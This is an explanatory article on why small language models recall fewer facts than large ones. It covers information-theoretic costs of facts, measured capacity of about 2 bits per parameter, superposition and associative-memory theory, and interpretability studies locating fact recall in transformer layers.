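# Why smaller language models know fewer facts: parameter count and stored knowledge

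## What a language model's size and its factual knowledge mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes a probability for everything that might come next. The size of a model is the number of its parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Small models now match much larger ones on many tests of mathematics and programming, but they still fail far more often when a question depends on remembering a fact, such as the year a particular museum opened. The usual explanation is that facts take up space in the parameters, so a small model has room for fewer of them. Testing that explanation requires some idea of what a model's size measures and how much space one fact needs.

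### Parameters, tokens and loss

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; an unusual name may need several. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through layers that combine them with the parameters, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It has no table of facts. It completes "The capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar" because training gave the parameters values that put most of the probability on that name.

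Those values start out random. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the software runs through a very large body of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives an error of 1, a probability of 1/4 gives 2, and a probability of 1/1,000 gives about 10. (Training software normally uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) The same formula applies to a wrong year and a misplaced comma, and ordinary pretraining has no separate reward for getting facts right. Later phases of training, on sample conversations and graded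 tasks, mainly shape how the model answers.

Small models do not necessarily train on less text. The Kimi Team (2025) pretrained Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Liquid AI extended pretraining for its 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5 models from 10 trillion tokens to 28 trillion. That is about 23,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 15 or 16 for Kimi K2. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different text and token counts are a poor measure of the number of distinct facts. Still, it suggests that small models do not lack facts merely because their training text was too short.

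### The range of sizes in late 2026

Phones set the lower end of the range, where memory is the constraint. Apple's 2026 models for its own devices include a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 3 billion parameters. At the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, it fills 6 gigabytes, half the memory of a top-end phone. Quantization, or storing each parameter with fewer bits, reduces this to 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Consumer Inference Systems*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of models running on phones, defines a small model as one that fits inside 8 gigabytes after quantization, including its working memory. At 4 bits per parameter, that leaves room for somewhat under 16 billion parameters.

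The largest models have a different design, called mixture-of-experts. Many of their parameters are divided into groups, the experts, and a routing component picks a few of the groups for each token. The size of such a model can be given as its total parameters, which are all that it contains, or its active parameters, which are those it uses for any one token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and about 104 billion active ones, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so it uses less than 4 percent of its parameters for each token. The company's announcement of the preceding model, *Kimi K3*, describes that model as the first open model (one whose weights anybody can download) to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot's large models have more than 2,000 times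 as many total parameters as Liquid AI's small ones, but less than 100 times as many active parameters.

Some phones now run sparse models too. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. All of them are stored in the phone's flash storage, which is too slow for swapping parameters token by token, so the system chooses a set of experts for each prompt and loads them into working memory. The active count matters most for speed, but only measurement can show whether the model's factual knowledge is closer to that of a 20-billion-parameter model or a 4-billion one.

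The sizes of the leading closed models are mostly unknown because the laboratories behind them do not disclose parameter counts (Li, 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*). Evidence on how knowledge varies with size therefore comes mainly from open models. Those Li used for calibration range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

### What a fact costs in bits

Researchers usually write a fact as a link between three things. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses a subject, a relationship and an object, such as Mongolia, capital and Ulaanbaatar. Li uses the same form but adds a condition that matters for storage. Nobody should be able to derive the object from other facts or from regularities in language. A person's birth date meets this condition, but their age does not, because it follows from the birth date and today's date.

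A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart, so picking one of K equally likely answers takes log₂ K bits. Li's example is a founding year. Suppose it could fall anywhere in a span of 500 years. Nine yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining span, are enough to find it, because 2⁹ = 512. Storing founding years therefore takes about 9 bits per institution, and no encoding can reduce that as long as all 500 years are equally likely. If some years are more likely than others, for example because most of the institutions are recent, the average falls somewhat.

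Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply the same arithmetic to a whole memory. Storing the answer to a question with ten equally likely answers takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a memory of 160 bits can hold the answers to 48 such questions. This estimate is generous because it leaves out the bits needed to record which questions the answers belong to. Recording which 48 out of 100 possible questions the memory covers would take roughly another 96 bits.

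A memory can also save space by being wrong some of the time. If it may give a wrong answer to a fraction D of the questions, the minimum cost of each answer is

log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

The term h(D) is the number of bits saved by not marking which answers are wrong, and the last term is the number saved by not storing the corrections. With ten possible answers and one error in ten, the storage needed per fact drops from 3.32 bits to about 2.54. Conversely, a memory with fewer than log₂ K bits per fact must get some answers wrong, even for facts that were in the training text and however good the training. Saying that a model "knows" a fact obscures this, because it suggests that the fact is either stored or not.

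### Questions of fact and questions of reasoning

A closed-book question is a factual question that a model must answer from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) contrasts this with an open-book exam, in which the system can look things up. One example, suggested by Li's work, is "In what year did Hackergame, a hacking contest at the University of Science and Technology of China, begin?" The answer is 2014. Someone who has forgotten it, or never came across it, cannot work it out by thinking longer.

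A model can work out how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly without having seen the question before. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, a divisor contains between zero and three 2s, between zero and two 3s, and either no 5 or one, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. The same method works for every other whole number, so the parameters that store it can help answer an unlimited number of questions, whereas those that store the date of Hackergame help answer one question and a few that follow from it. Wang and colleagues make a related point: where one stored fact supports many derived answers, reasoning reduces how many facts a model must store but does not remove the limit on memory.

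A small model can be good at questions that require reasoning and poor at questions that require broad knowledge. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dense model of 3 billion parameters scored 94.3 on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. That score puts it level with DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2.5 (one trillion). Every answer in the contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, which would take about 10 bits to store, much the same as a founding year. The model doesn't need to store the answer, though, because it can work it out from the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the same model trails larger ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning skill compresses into few parameters while broad knowledge does not.

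Their result is consistent with that reading but doesn't establish it. The team started from a small model specialized for programming and trained it intensively on mathematics, code and science problems, so part of the gap may come from what they chose to train it on. GPQA-Diamond also tests both knowledge and reasoning. Xu and colleagues class it as knowledge-intensive, whereas Artificial Analysis lists it under scientific reasoning and uses a separate test for knowledge. Most real questions need both. A doctor's question about a drug interaction may need two remembered facts and one inference, and a model that lacks either fact will reason its way to a wrong answer.

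### Common facts and rare ones

Some facts appear in text much more often than others. Zipf's law describes this pattern. If items are ranked from most to least frequent, an item's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. The law is best known for words, and Li applies it to knowledge on the web.

An idealized case shows how unevenly training text covers facts. Suppose the text contains a million facts, of which the most common appears a million times, the thousandth most common a thousand times, and the rarest once. Each appearance, in any wording, is called an exposure. There are about 14.4 million exposures in all, and the top 1,000 facts account for 52 percent of them. The 900,000 rarest facts, known as the long tail, account for only 16 percent, and none of them appears more than ten times. Real text does not follow this pattern exactly, but most of its mentions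 are still of common facts, even though most facts are rare.

How much a model appears to know depends heavily on the questions it is asked. Even a small model does well on a quiz about capitals and famous presidents, which are popular subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* used two question sets, PopQA and EntityQuestions, that also cover obscure subjects. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many documents in its pretraining text relate to that question.

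### The argument in outline

Small language models know fewer facts because storing a fact takes bits, each parameter holds a limited number of bits, and training fills that capacity with common material first.

Together, the first two claims imply that a model can hold at most cP/b facts, where P is its number of parameters, c is the number of bits of factual information each parameter can hold, and b is the average number of bits a fact takes up. The number c, called the capacity ratio, differs from the 16 or 4 bits a computer uses to store a parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates c at about 2 from experiments. The limit is optimistic because the same parameters also have to hold grammar, vocabulary and methods for solving problems. Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, skills and language. This is an idealization, since one parameter can serve several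 purposes, but it shows that everything else that lowers the loss leaves less room for facts.

A model's size limits how many facts it can store, and training affects which ones it keeps. Pretraining lowers the average loss over tokens, so a fact that appears ten thousand times has ten thousand times as many chances to reduce the loss as one that appears once. A model without room for both should therefore keep the more common one. Li describes the result as a frequency cutoff, with most facts above it stored and most below it missing, and says the cutoff is lower for larger models.

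Each claim could be wrong, or right but unimportant. Facts might take less capacity to store than they seem to, if they share more structure than a random list of years. Better training might raise the capacity ratio, so a new small model could hold as much as an old large one. Current models might store far less than they could, limited mainly by how efficiently they learn from a few exposures to a fact. Or small models might store the facts in their weights but fail to recall them when a question requires them.

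## How a network stores a fact in its weights

The limit of cP/b facts comes from counting the bits a model's parameters can hold. It does not explain how a network uses its weights to turn "Mongolia" into "Ulaanbaatar". Researchers have studied this by tracing single facts through trained models and by calculating how many facts a layer could hold in principle. They still disagree about where facts are stored, but the theory gives a fairly clear reason why the number of facts grows with the number of parameters.

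### One prompt, layer by layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, using several sets of parameters, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector, so a layer changes x to x + a + m, where a comes from attention and m from the feed-forward part. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position.

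*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced facts through GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers). For each model, the researchers used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

In "Beats Music", the word "Music" alone could belong to thousands of names. Attention in the early layers copies information from "Beats" to the position of "Music", so the vector there comes to represent the company. Feed-forward layers then add the company's attributes to that vector. To measure this, Geva and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary tokens that the subject's vector most resembled at each layer and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50 percent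 in the upper layers. For Iron Man, GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

At this stage the vector holds many attributes of Beats Music, including its owner. The final position, at "by", first takes in information about the relation ("is owned by") and then, in higher layers, information about the subject. Blocking the flow from the relation words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking the flow from the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent. In 68 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer favored the right answer over every other token. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting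 it rather than passing along an answer that already stood out.

The network does not retrieve every fact this way. Feed-forward layers produced the answer directly in 31 percent of the prompts, sometimes after attention had already done so. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that several heads can each contribute part of the evidence for an answer, and that some information about the subject reaches the final position through the relation words.

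### The search for a fact's location

The idea that feed-forward layers hold the facts came from their formula. Leaving out constant terms, the output is

FF(x) = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where the sum runs over the layer's hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron has a vector kᵢ, its key, and a vector vᵢ, its value. It measures how well the input x matches the key, passes the result through a simple function φ, and adds the value in that proportion. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the model has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this is almost the formula of an older kind of artificial memory. They conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and each value favors the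 tokens that tend to follow it. A key matching Beats Music could then bring up a value close to "Apple".

According to *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that particular "knowledge neurons" store particular facts, and found that stronger activity in these neurons was associated with stronger expression of the fact.

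Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole layers that matter for recalling a fact, using a method called causal tracing. They ran a prompt normally and saved the internal vectors, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which destroyed the answer. They then put back the saved vectors at one place at a time to see where the answer recovered. In one example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" as the city of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. Meng and colleagues found that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the subject's last token, did most to restore answers. Their editing method, ROME, changes a feed-forward weight matrix so that the model gives a different answer, and it worked best at about the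 same place. The tracing result has held up on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, where *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports that the feed-forward effect is strongest in layers 3 to 10.

Successfully editing a fact at a layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and, for each fact, compared the causal tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. An edit can evidently override a fact without being made where the fact is stored. Causal tracing may still be right about where the information appears, but the success of the edits does not confirm this.

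Knowledge neurons have held up less well in later tests. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that the same editing methods can also change how a model handles certain points of grammar, and calls the thesis "at best, an oversimplification". *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats Dai and colleagues' procedure on 20 prompts in a layer of 3,072 neurons. The procedure identified many of the same neurons for nearly every prompt, whatever the fact. Switching off the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, when it should have lowered it if those neurons stored the answers. This result may not apply to Dai and colleagues' own experiments, which used BERT, a model that reads text in both directions.

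Later experiments suggest that most facts need several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In some layers they replaced Merkel's vector with one from the same prompt about Bill Gates, then checked whether the model still answered "German". If it did, the fact did not need those layers. Counting the starting vector, facts needed about 6 steps on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 8 in Qwen3 8B, and the layers involved were often not adjacent. For more than 80 percent of facts, a different set of layers could produce the answer, although Hochman and colleagues could not tell whether the models use these other layers in normal operation.

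Fact recall is partly localized. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells", neurons in early layers that each respond to one particular person or thing. Activating one of these neurons at a placeholder word can let the model recall facts about the matching entity. The evidence is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the six other models tested. But a neuron that identifies a person need not store that person's birthplace or employer, so the facts themselves could still be spread over many layers.

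Giving each fact its own neuron would also use only a small part of a layer's estimated capacity. A feed-forward layer with a width of 1,000 and 4,000 neurons has 8 million parameters, so it would store 4,000 facts at 2,000 parameters each. At the estimated capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, the same layer could hold 16 million bits, or 1.6 million facts of 10 bits each. Facts would have to share parameters for the layer to come anywhere near that number.

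### Superposition

Many vectors can share a space because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, so a model of width 1,000 could represent only 1,000 items if their directions could not overlap. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which the number of directions grows exponentially with d if small overlaps are allowed. Storing more items than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

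The overlap between two directions is the dot product of their unit vectors, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in d dimensions, it is a sum of d terms, each about 1/d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Because the terms mostly cancel, the sum is typically about √d × 1/d, or 1/√d, in size. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

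The price is interference. Suppose a vector is the sum of several items' directions, and the network checks for one item by taking the dot product with its direction. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, write the result as the item's own signal plus its overlaps with all the others. The signal is 1, and 100 other items add noise of about √(100/d). If the network treats any result above 0.5 as a sign that the item is present, the chance of missing an item that really is there falls quickly as the width grows:

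| Width d | Typical overlap of two directions | Typical noise from 100 other items | Chance of missing the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 31% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 6,400 | 0.0125 | 0.125 | 0.003% |

Quadrupling the width halves the noise. Only the items the vector carries at once add noise, even if the model has directions for millions of others. A stronger signal helps in the same way as less noise. Smith and colleagues build on this in a law that relates recall to model size and to how often a topic appears in training text.

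Random directions are an idealization, because training can make the directions overlap less or leave related items crowded together. Still, Smith and colleagues cite measurements on four families of open models in which squared overlaps fall in proportion to 1/d, as they would for random directions.

### How many associations a layer can hold

The simplest associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors, is a single weight matrix W. Adding the d × d matrix of products v kᵀ to W stores the link from a subject's vector k to an answer's vector v. Multiplying W by k then returns v, plus interference from every other stored pair.

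Interference limits how many pairs a matrix can store. In a matrix of width d, every other stored pair adds noise equal to the overlap between the two subjects times the overlap between the two answers, or about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. With N pairs and random signs, the total is about √N/d. A matrix of width 1,000 has a million parameters. If it stores 10,000 facts, the typical noise on any one answer is √10,000/1,000 = 0.1, against a signal of 1. The right answer must score higher than 10,000 candidates, and the largest of 10,000 noise values will be nearly four times the typical one, or about 0.4, still well below the signal. A matrix of width 2,000 has four times as many parameters and can store four times as many facts, 40,000, with the same typical noise of 0.1. If the subjects' vectors all had to be perpendicular, the first matrix could store only 1,000 facts.

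Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that, for random vectors, the number of associations a single matrix can store grows in proportion to its parameters, apart from logarithmic factors, provided that different subjects have different answers. A feed-forward layer scales the same way even when subjects share an answer, as people born in the same year do. They also trained small memories of both kinds, and the largest set each could recall with at least 99 percent accuracy followed the predicted pattern.

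Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, built a feed-forward layer that stores F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, closing most of the remaining gap between theoretical constructions and the most efficient memory possible. No design can scale better if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, because storing F facts with V possible answers each takes F log₂ V bits. This is the same calculation that gave 9 bits for a founding year.

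The limit on stored facts is proportional to parameter count only if the bits per parameter are also limited. Other theoretical work shows that a network can memorize N labels with only about √N parameters, but Nichani and colleagues point out that each parameter would then need about √N bits of precision, so the total number of bits still grows in proportion to N. Real models store parameters in 16 bits or fewer, which is too few for this when N is large.

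The constructions are a better guide to how capacity grows than to how large it is. Garcia and colleagues' best construction needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained in the ordinary way to store the same number of facts. Their analysis also shows why a layer's nominal capacity can be larger than its useful capacity. Attention gives the feed-forward layer an imperfect copy of the subject's vector, and the copy gets less accurate as the number of irrelevant words in the prompt grows. A layer that stores so many facts that right answers barely outscore wrong ones will therefore make mistakes. Interference also increases when the vectors for subjects or answers are close together, so a model needs more parameters to store the same number of such facts.

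### Facts in attention weights and embeddings

Attention heads can also store facts this way. After a head chooses which earlier positions to draw on, it multiplies their vectors by its own matrices, which can turn a subject's vector into an answer's vector just as W does. Geva and colleagues found that, in cases where attention had extracted the answer, a head's parameters already linked the subject to the answer 30 percent of the time in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with no feed-forward part can recall every fact in an artificial task if the number of its attention parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, models with no feed-forward layers reached the same capacity ratio as ordinary ones at 1,000 exposures per fact, but fell behind by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100 exposures.

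A network can also store facts in its embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small transformers in which each subject was a single token. Each subject's starting vector became a sum of vectors for its attributes, and the feed-forward layer learned only to select the attribute that matched the relation. When they froze that layer and gave the subjects suitable new starting vectors, the model answered questions about a new set of facts without further training, so the layer could not have been storing the original facts.

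This arrangement lets the layers stay very small. Basareh and colleagues found that the width needed to memorize N random facts grew only with the logarithm of N. A one-layer transformer with 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table memorized 49,920 facts. But the embedding table had a row for every entity and held 99 percent of the parameters. With the table included, storage leveled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the earlier estimate of 2.

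Ordinary models cannot store most of their facts in the embedding table. GPT-2 and GPT-J have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and most people's names take several tokens that they share with other names. Geva and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of a subject's tokens and looked at the top 50 tokens associated with the result. About 4 percent of them were attributes of the subject in GPT-2 and 12 percent in GPT-J, compared with nearly 50 percent higher up in the network. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real models a similar structure might form in the intermediate layers, once the network has combined the tokens of a name.

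## How many bits of fact a parameter can hold

Theory shows that the number of facts a network can store grows in proportion to its parameters, but it does not give the constant. Measuring this constant, the capacity ratio, requires training text that contains an exactly known number of bits of fact. Web text is unsuitable because nobody can list the facts in it or say how often each one appears, so most researchers have trained small models on made-up facts.

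### A million invented people

The estimate of 2 bits per parameter comes from *Physics of Language Models*, for which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented up to 20 million people. A program chose each person's name and attributes at random and wrote a six-sentence biography. In one, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

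The draws are independent, so no attribute helps to predict another, and the number of options gives the exact cost of each one:

| Attribute | Equally likely options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 (12 months × 28 days × 200 years) | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

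The sixth sentence names the city where the person works. This is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so it adds no bits.

Each time a person came up, the program chose one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentences, which allows about 11 trillion different biographies per person. A model with 1,000 exposures to Anya Forger was therefore trained on the same facts in 1,000 different wordings, and memorizing sentences would not have helped it much. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, mostly of a slightly modernized GPT-2 design, from random starting values and only on biographies. One run, with 10 million people and 1,000 exposures each, took 64 graphics processors eight and a half days.

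### From loss to stored bits

Counting right answers would understate what a model has stored. A model that has narrowed a person's university down to four candidates holds some information, even though it will usually name the wrong one. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* gives the example of recalling someone's birth year but not the full date.

The loss captures this partial knowledge, but an average over a whole biography would also include filler, such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members". Most of the words are filler, which a model can predict without knowing anything about the person. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added up the loss only on the tokens of names and attribute values.

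A model that has stored nothing about a person assigns equal probability to each of the 300 universities, so its loss on the right one is log₂ 300 = 8.23 bits. If training raises the probability of the right university to 1/4, the loss falls to 2 bits, and the model must have stored at least the difference, 6.23 bits. Once the probability reaches 1, the loss is 0 and the model has stored all 8.23 bits.

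That difference is a minimum for any design of network. If a model's weights have W possible settings, they hold log₂ W bits. Each setting makes one fixed set of predictions, so it can do well on only a small share of the data sets that the random draws might have produced. To do well on whichever data set comes up, training needs enough settings to choose from. For N values with T equally likely options each, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that

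log₂ W ≥ N (log₂ T − L),

where L is the average loss on a value, in bits. The proof depends on the data being random. With one fixed set of biographies, a programmer could write the answers into the model's code and leave it no parameters at all.

A model also stores information when it learns which names exist. The program could produce 160 million different names, but only a million of them exist. A model that has learned those million still cannot predict which person comes next, so its loss on a name cannot fall to zero, but it can fall from log₂ 160,000,000 to log₂ 1,000,000 bits. The difference is log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits per person.

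The capacity ratio puts the two parts together:

R = [N (log₂ N₀ − L_name) + N (log₂ S₀ − L_value)] / P.

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes (about 2^47.6), and P the number of parameters. L_name is the average loss on a name, and L_value is the average loss on all of a person's attributes together. If the model has learned everything, R equals the number of bits in the data divided by P, which Allen-Zhu and Li call the maximum ratio. Adding people raises the maximum ratio without limit, and the measured R rises with it until the model can store no more.

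### Two bits, or one

With 1,000 exposures per person, the highest ratio was at least 2 bits per parameter across the whole range of model sizes, whether the models were deep and narrow or shallow and wide, and no model exceeded 2.3. One model could reach a high peak by chance, so it matters more that every model with a maximum ratio of 1.8 or less learned its biographies almost perfectly. For this kind of data, storing B bits of fact therefore takes about B/1.8 parameters.

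Storing facts about a million people takes 54.9 bits per person, 7.3 for the name and 47.6 for the other facts. That is about 55 million bits in total, which need about 30 million parameters. With ten million people, each name takes only 4 bits, because a larger share of the possible names is used. The total is then 516 million bits, which need about 287 million parameters.

With only 100 exposures, the peak was a little over 1 bit per parameter, so storing the same million biographies would take a model up to twice as large. The figure is lower because training was unfinished, and more exposures bring the same models up to 2 bits per parameter. But the lower figure applies to a model whose training text contains a fact only 100 times.

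Allen-Zhu and Li found that the peak stayed at 2 bits per parameter or above when they replaced the biographies with random identity codes, varying the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of options for each part of a code from 10 to 10,000. Biographies written by LLaMA 2 gave slightly less, probably because the model added irrelevant details that took up room. Models with the LLaMA and Mistral architectures matched GPT-2 at 1,000 exposures per fact, but GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much at 100. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to a feed-forward layer that is harder to train.

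A model that can complete a familiar sentence may still fail to answer a question about it. The researchers tested for this by briefly training each model on questions and answers about half the people, then asking it about the other half. The models answered nearly as well as they completed biographies, except that those at the storage limit gave fewer correct answers, by a factor of about 1.2.

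*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), by another team, repeats the biography test and reports about 2 bits per parameter, both for ordinary models and for models that run the same layers several times. Looping adds computation but no parameters, and it did not increase capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li left the unused rows of the embedding table out of their parameter count, which raises the number of bits per parameter. The biographies use only 3,275 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so GPT-2 small, normally a model of 124 million parameters, counts as 88 million. Including the unused rows would lower its result from 2 bits per parameter to about 1.4. The difference is smaller for large models, where the embedding table is a smaller share of the total.

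### Why another method gives 3.6

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. To measure how much of its particular training data a model retains, they had to separate memorization from generalization. In their example, a training text gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, and a model that produces this number may have memorized it or learned to multiply.

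Morris and colleagues measured information by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help, and the number of bits is the model's total loss on the text. They compared the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model alone and 30 bits with both models, the trained model has retained 70 bits about that passage. Morris and colleagues call this unintended memorization. Anything the reference model can also predict, including sums, grammar and common phrases, counts as generalization.

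Researchers measured capacity by training models on random tokens, which have no patterns to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They trained models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences. The models memorized the small sets completely, but beyond a certain size, adding data no longer increased the total amount memorized. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total leveled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across 16 model designs, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. *How much can language models memorize?*, the 2026 version of the paper, keeps the headline figure of 3.6 bits per parameter.

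Random sequences are easier to store than facts in one respect, because the model only has to continue each sequence from the exact tokens that preceded it in training. A biography model has to produce a birth date after any of 50 templates, with the sentences in any order, and must also store the templates and the rules for reading them. The biography count leaves out the bits used for those templates and rules, whereas the random-token count includes everything the model retains. The random-sequence models also trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so each sequence in a set of 36,000 appeared about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures per person for the biographies.

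On real text, the method does not count facts. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text and found that unintended memorization rose until the model was full, then fell as the data set grew, because the model began to learn patterns that also helped with unseen text. By this measure, a model trained on the whole web would have retained almost nothing about the average passage. It could still name the capital of Mongolia, but so could the reference model, so the method counts that as generalization. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a fair estimate of raw storage in small GPT-style models, but dividing it by 9 does not give the number of founding years a parameter can hold.

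The number of bits per parameter varies even for raw storage. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random data and six model widths, and obtained 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity again grew linearly with model size. Such results measure what a particular training procedure stored, so they are lower bounds on a design's capacity, and better training could raise them.

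### Real facts and the size of Wikidata

Real facts are messier than either kind of invented data, because some attributes can be partly guessed and values differ in length. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used a commercial table of 10 million Chinese companies with 22 columns, including each company's legal representative, founding date and longitude. They gave a model the company and the attribute in a fixed wording and trained it to produce the value. They defined the model's capacity as the largest set of facts from which it could reproduce at least 95 percent exactly. This measure ignores partial knowledge, so it does not convert directly into bits.

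Capacity grew linearly with size, if size leaves out the embedding table. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such parameters also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Training time mattered a great deal. Each pass through the data, or epoch, gives every fact one exposure. With fewer than about 35 epochs the models could hardly reach the 95 percent standard at all, and capacity then rose quickly and flattened out near 1,000 epochs. Lu and colleagues fitted this with

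C = C* − α e^(−βE),

where E is the number of epochs, C* is the capacity after unlimited training, and α and β are constants. As a check, they gave a model 10 percent more facts than its C*, and it still fell short of the standard after 3,000 epochs.

Lu and colleagues then extended the line to Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. They estimated that memorizing all of it in 100 epochs would take about 1,000 billion parameters outside the embedding table, or 67 per fact. If every value were one of 100 million equally likely entities, storing it would take 27 bits, and the estimate would imply only 0.4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, Wikidata would fit into about 200 billion parameters. The estimate is also for a model more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one they trained. It supports the claim that no small model could hold Wikidata, but the exact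 size could easily be off by a factor of five.

Part of the inefficiency may come from storing the same information twice. Lu and colleagues trained models to give a company's registration number and also to name the company that has a given number. Learning both directions took as much room as learning two unrelated sets of facts. The same was true of companies' longitudes and the differences between them, even though the differences can be calculated from the longitudes. Learning one attribute of a company helped a model learn another only when the two matched closely, as with a company's type and the code for that type. Models also memorized fewer facts when they had to learn a skill at the same time, in this case judging the sentiment of product reviews.

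### The smallest network that remembers everything

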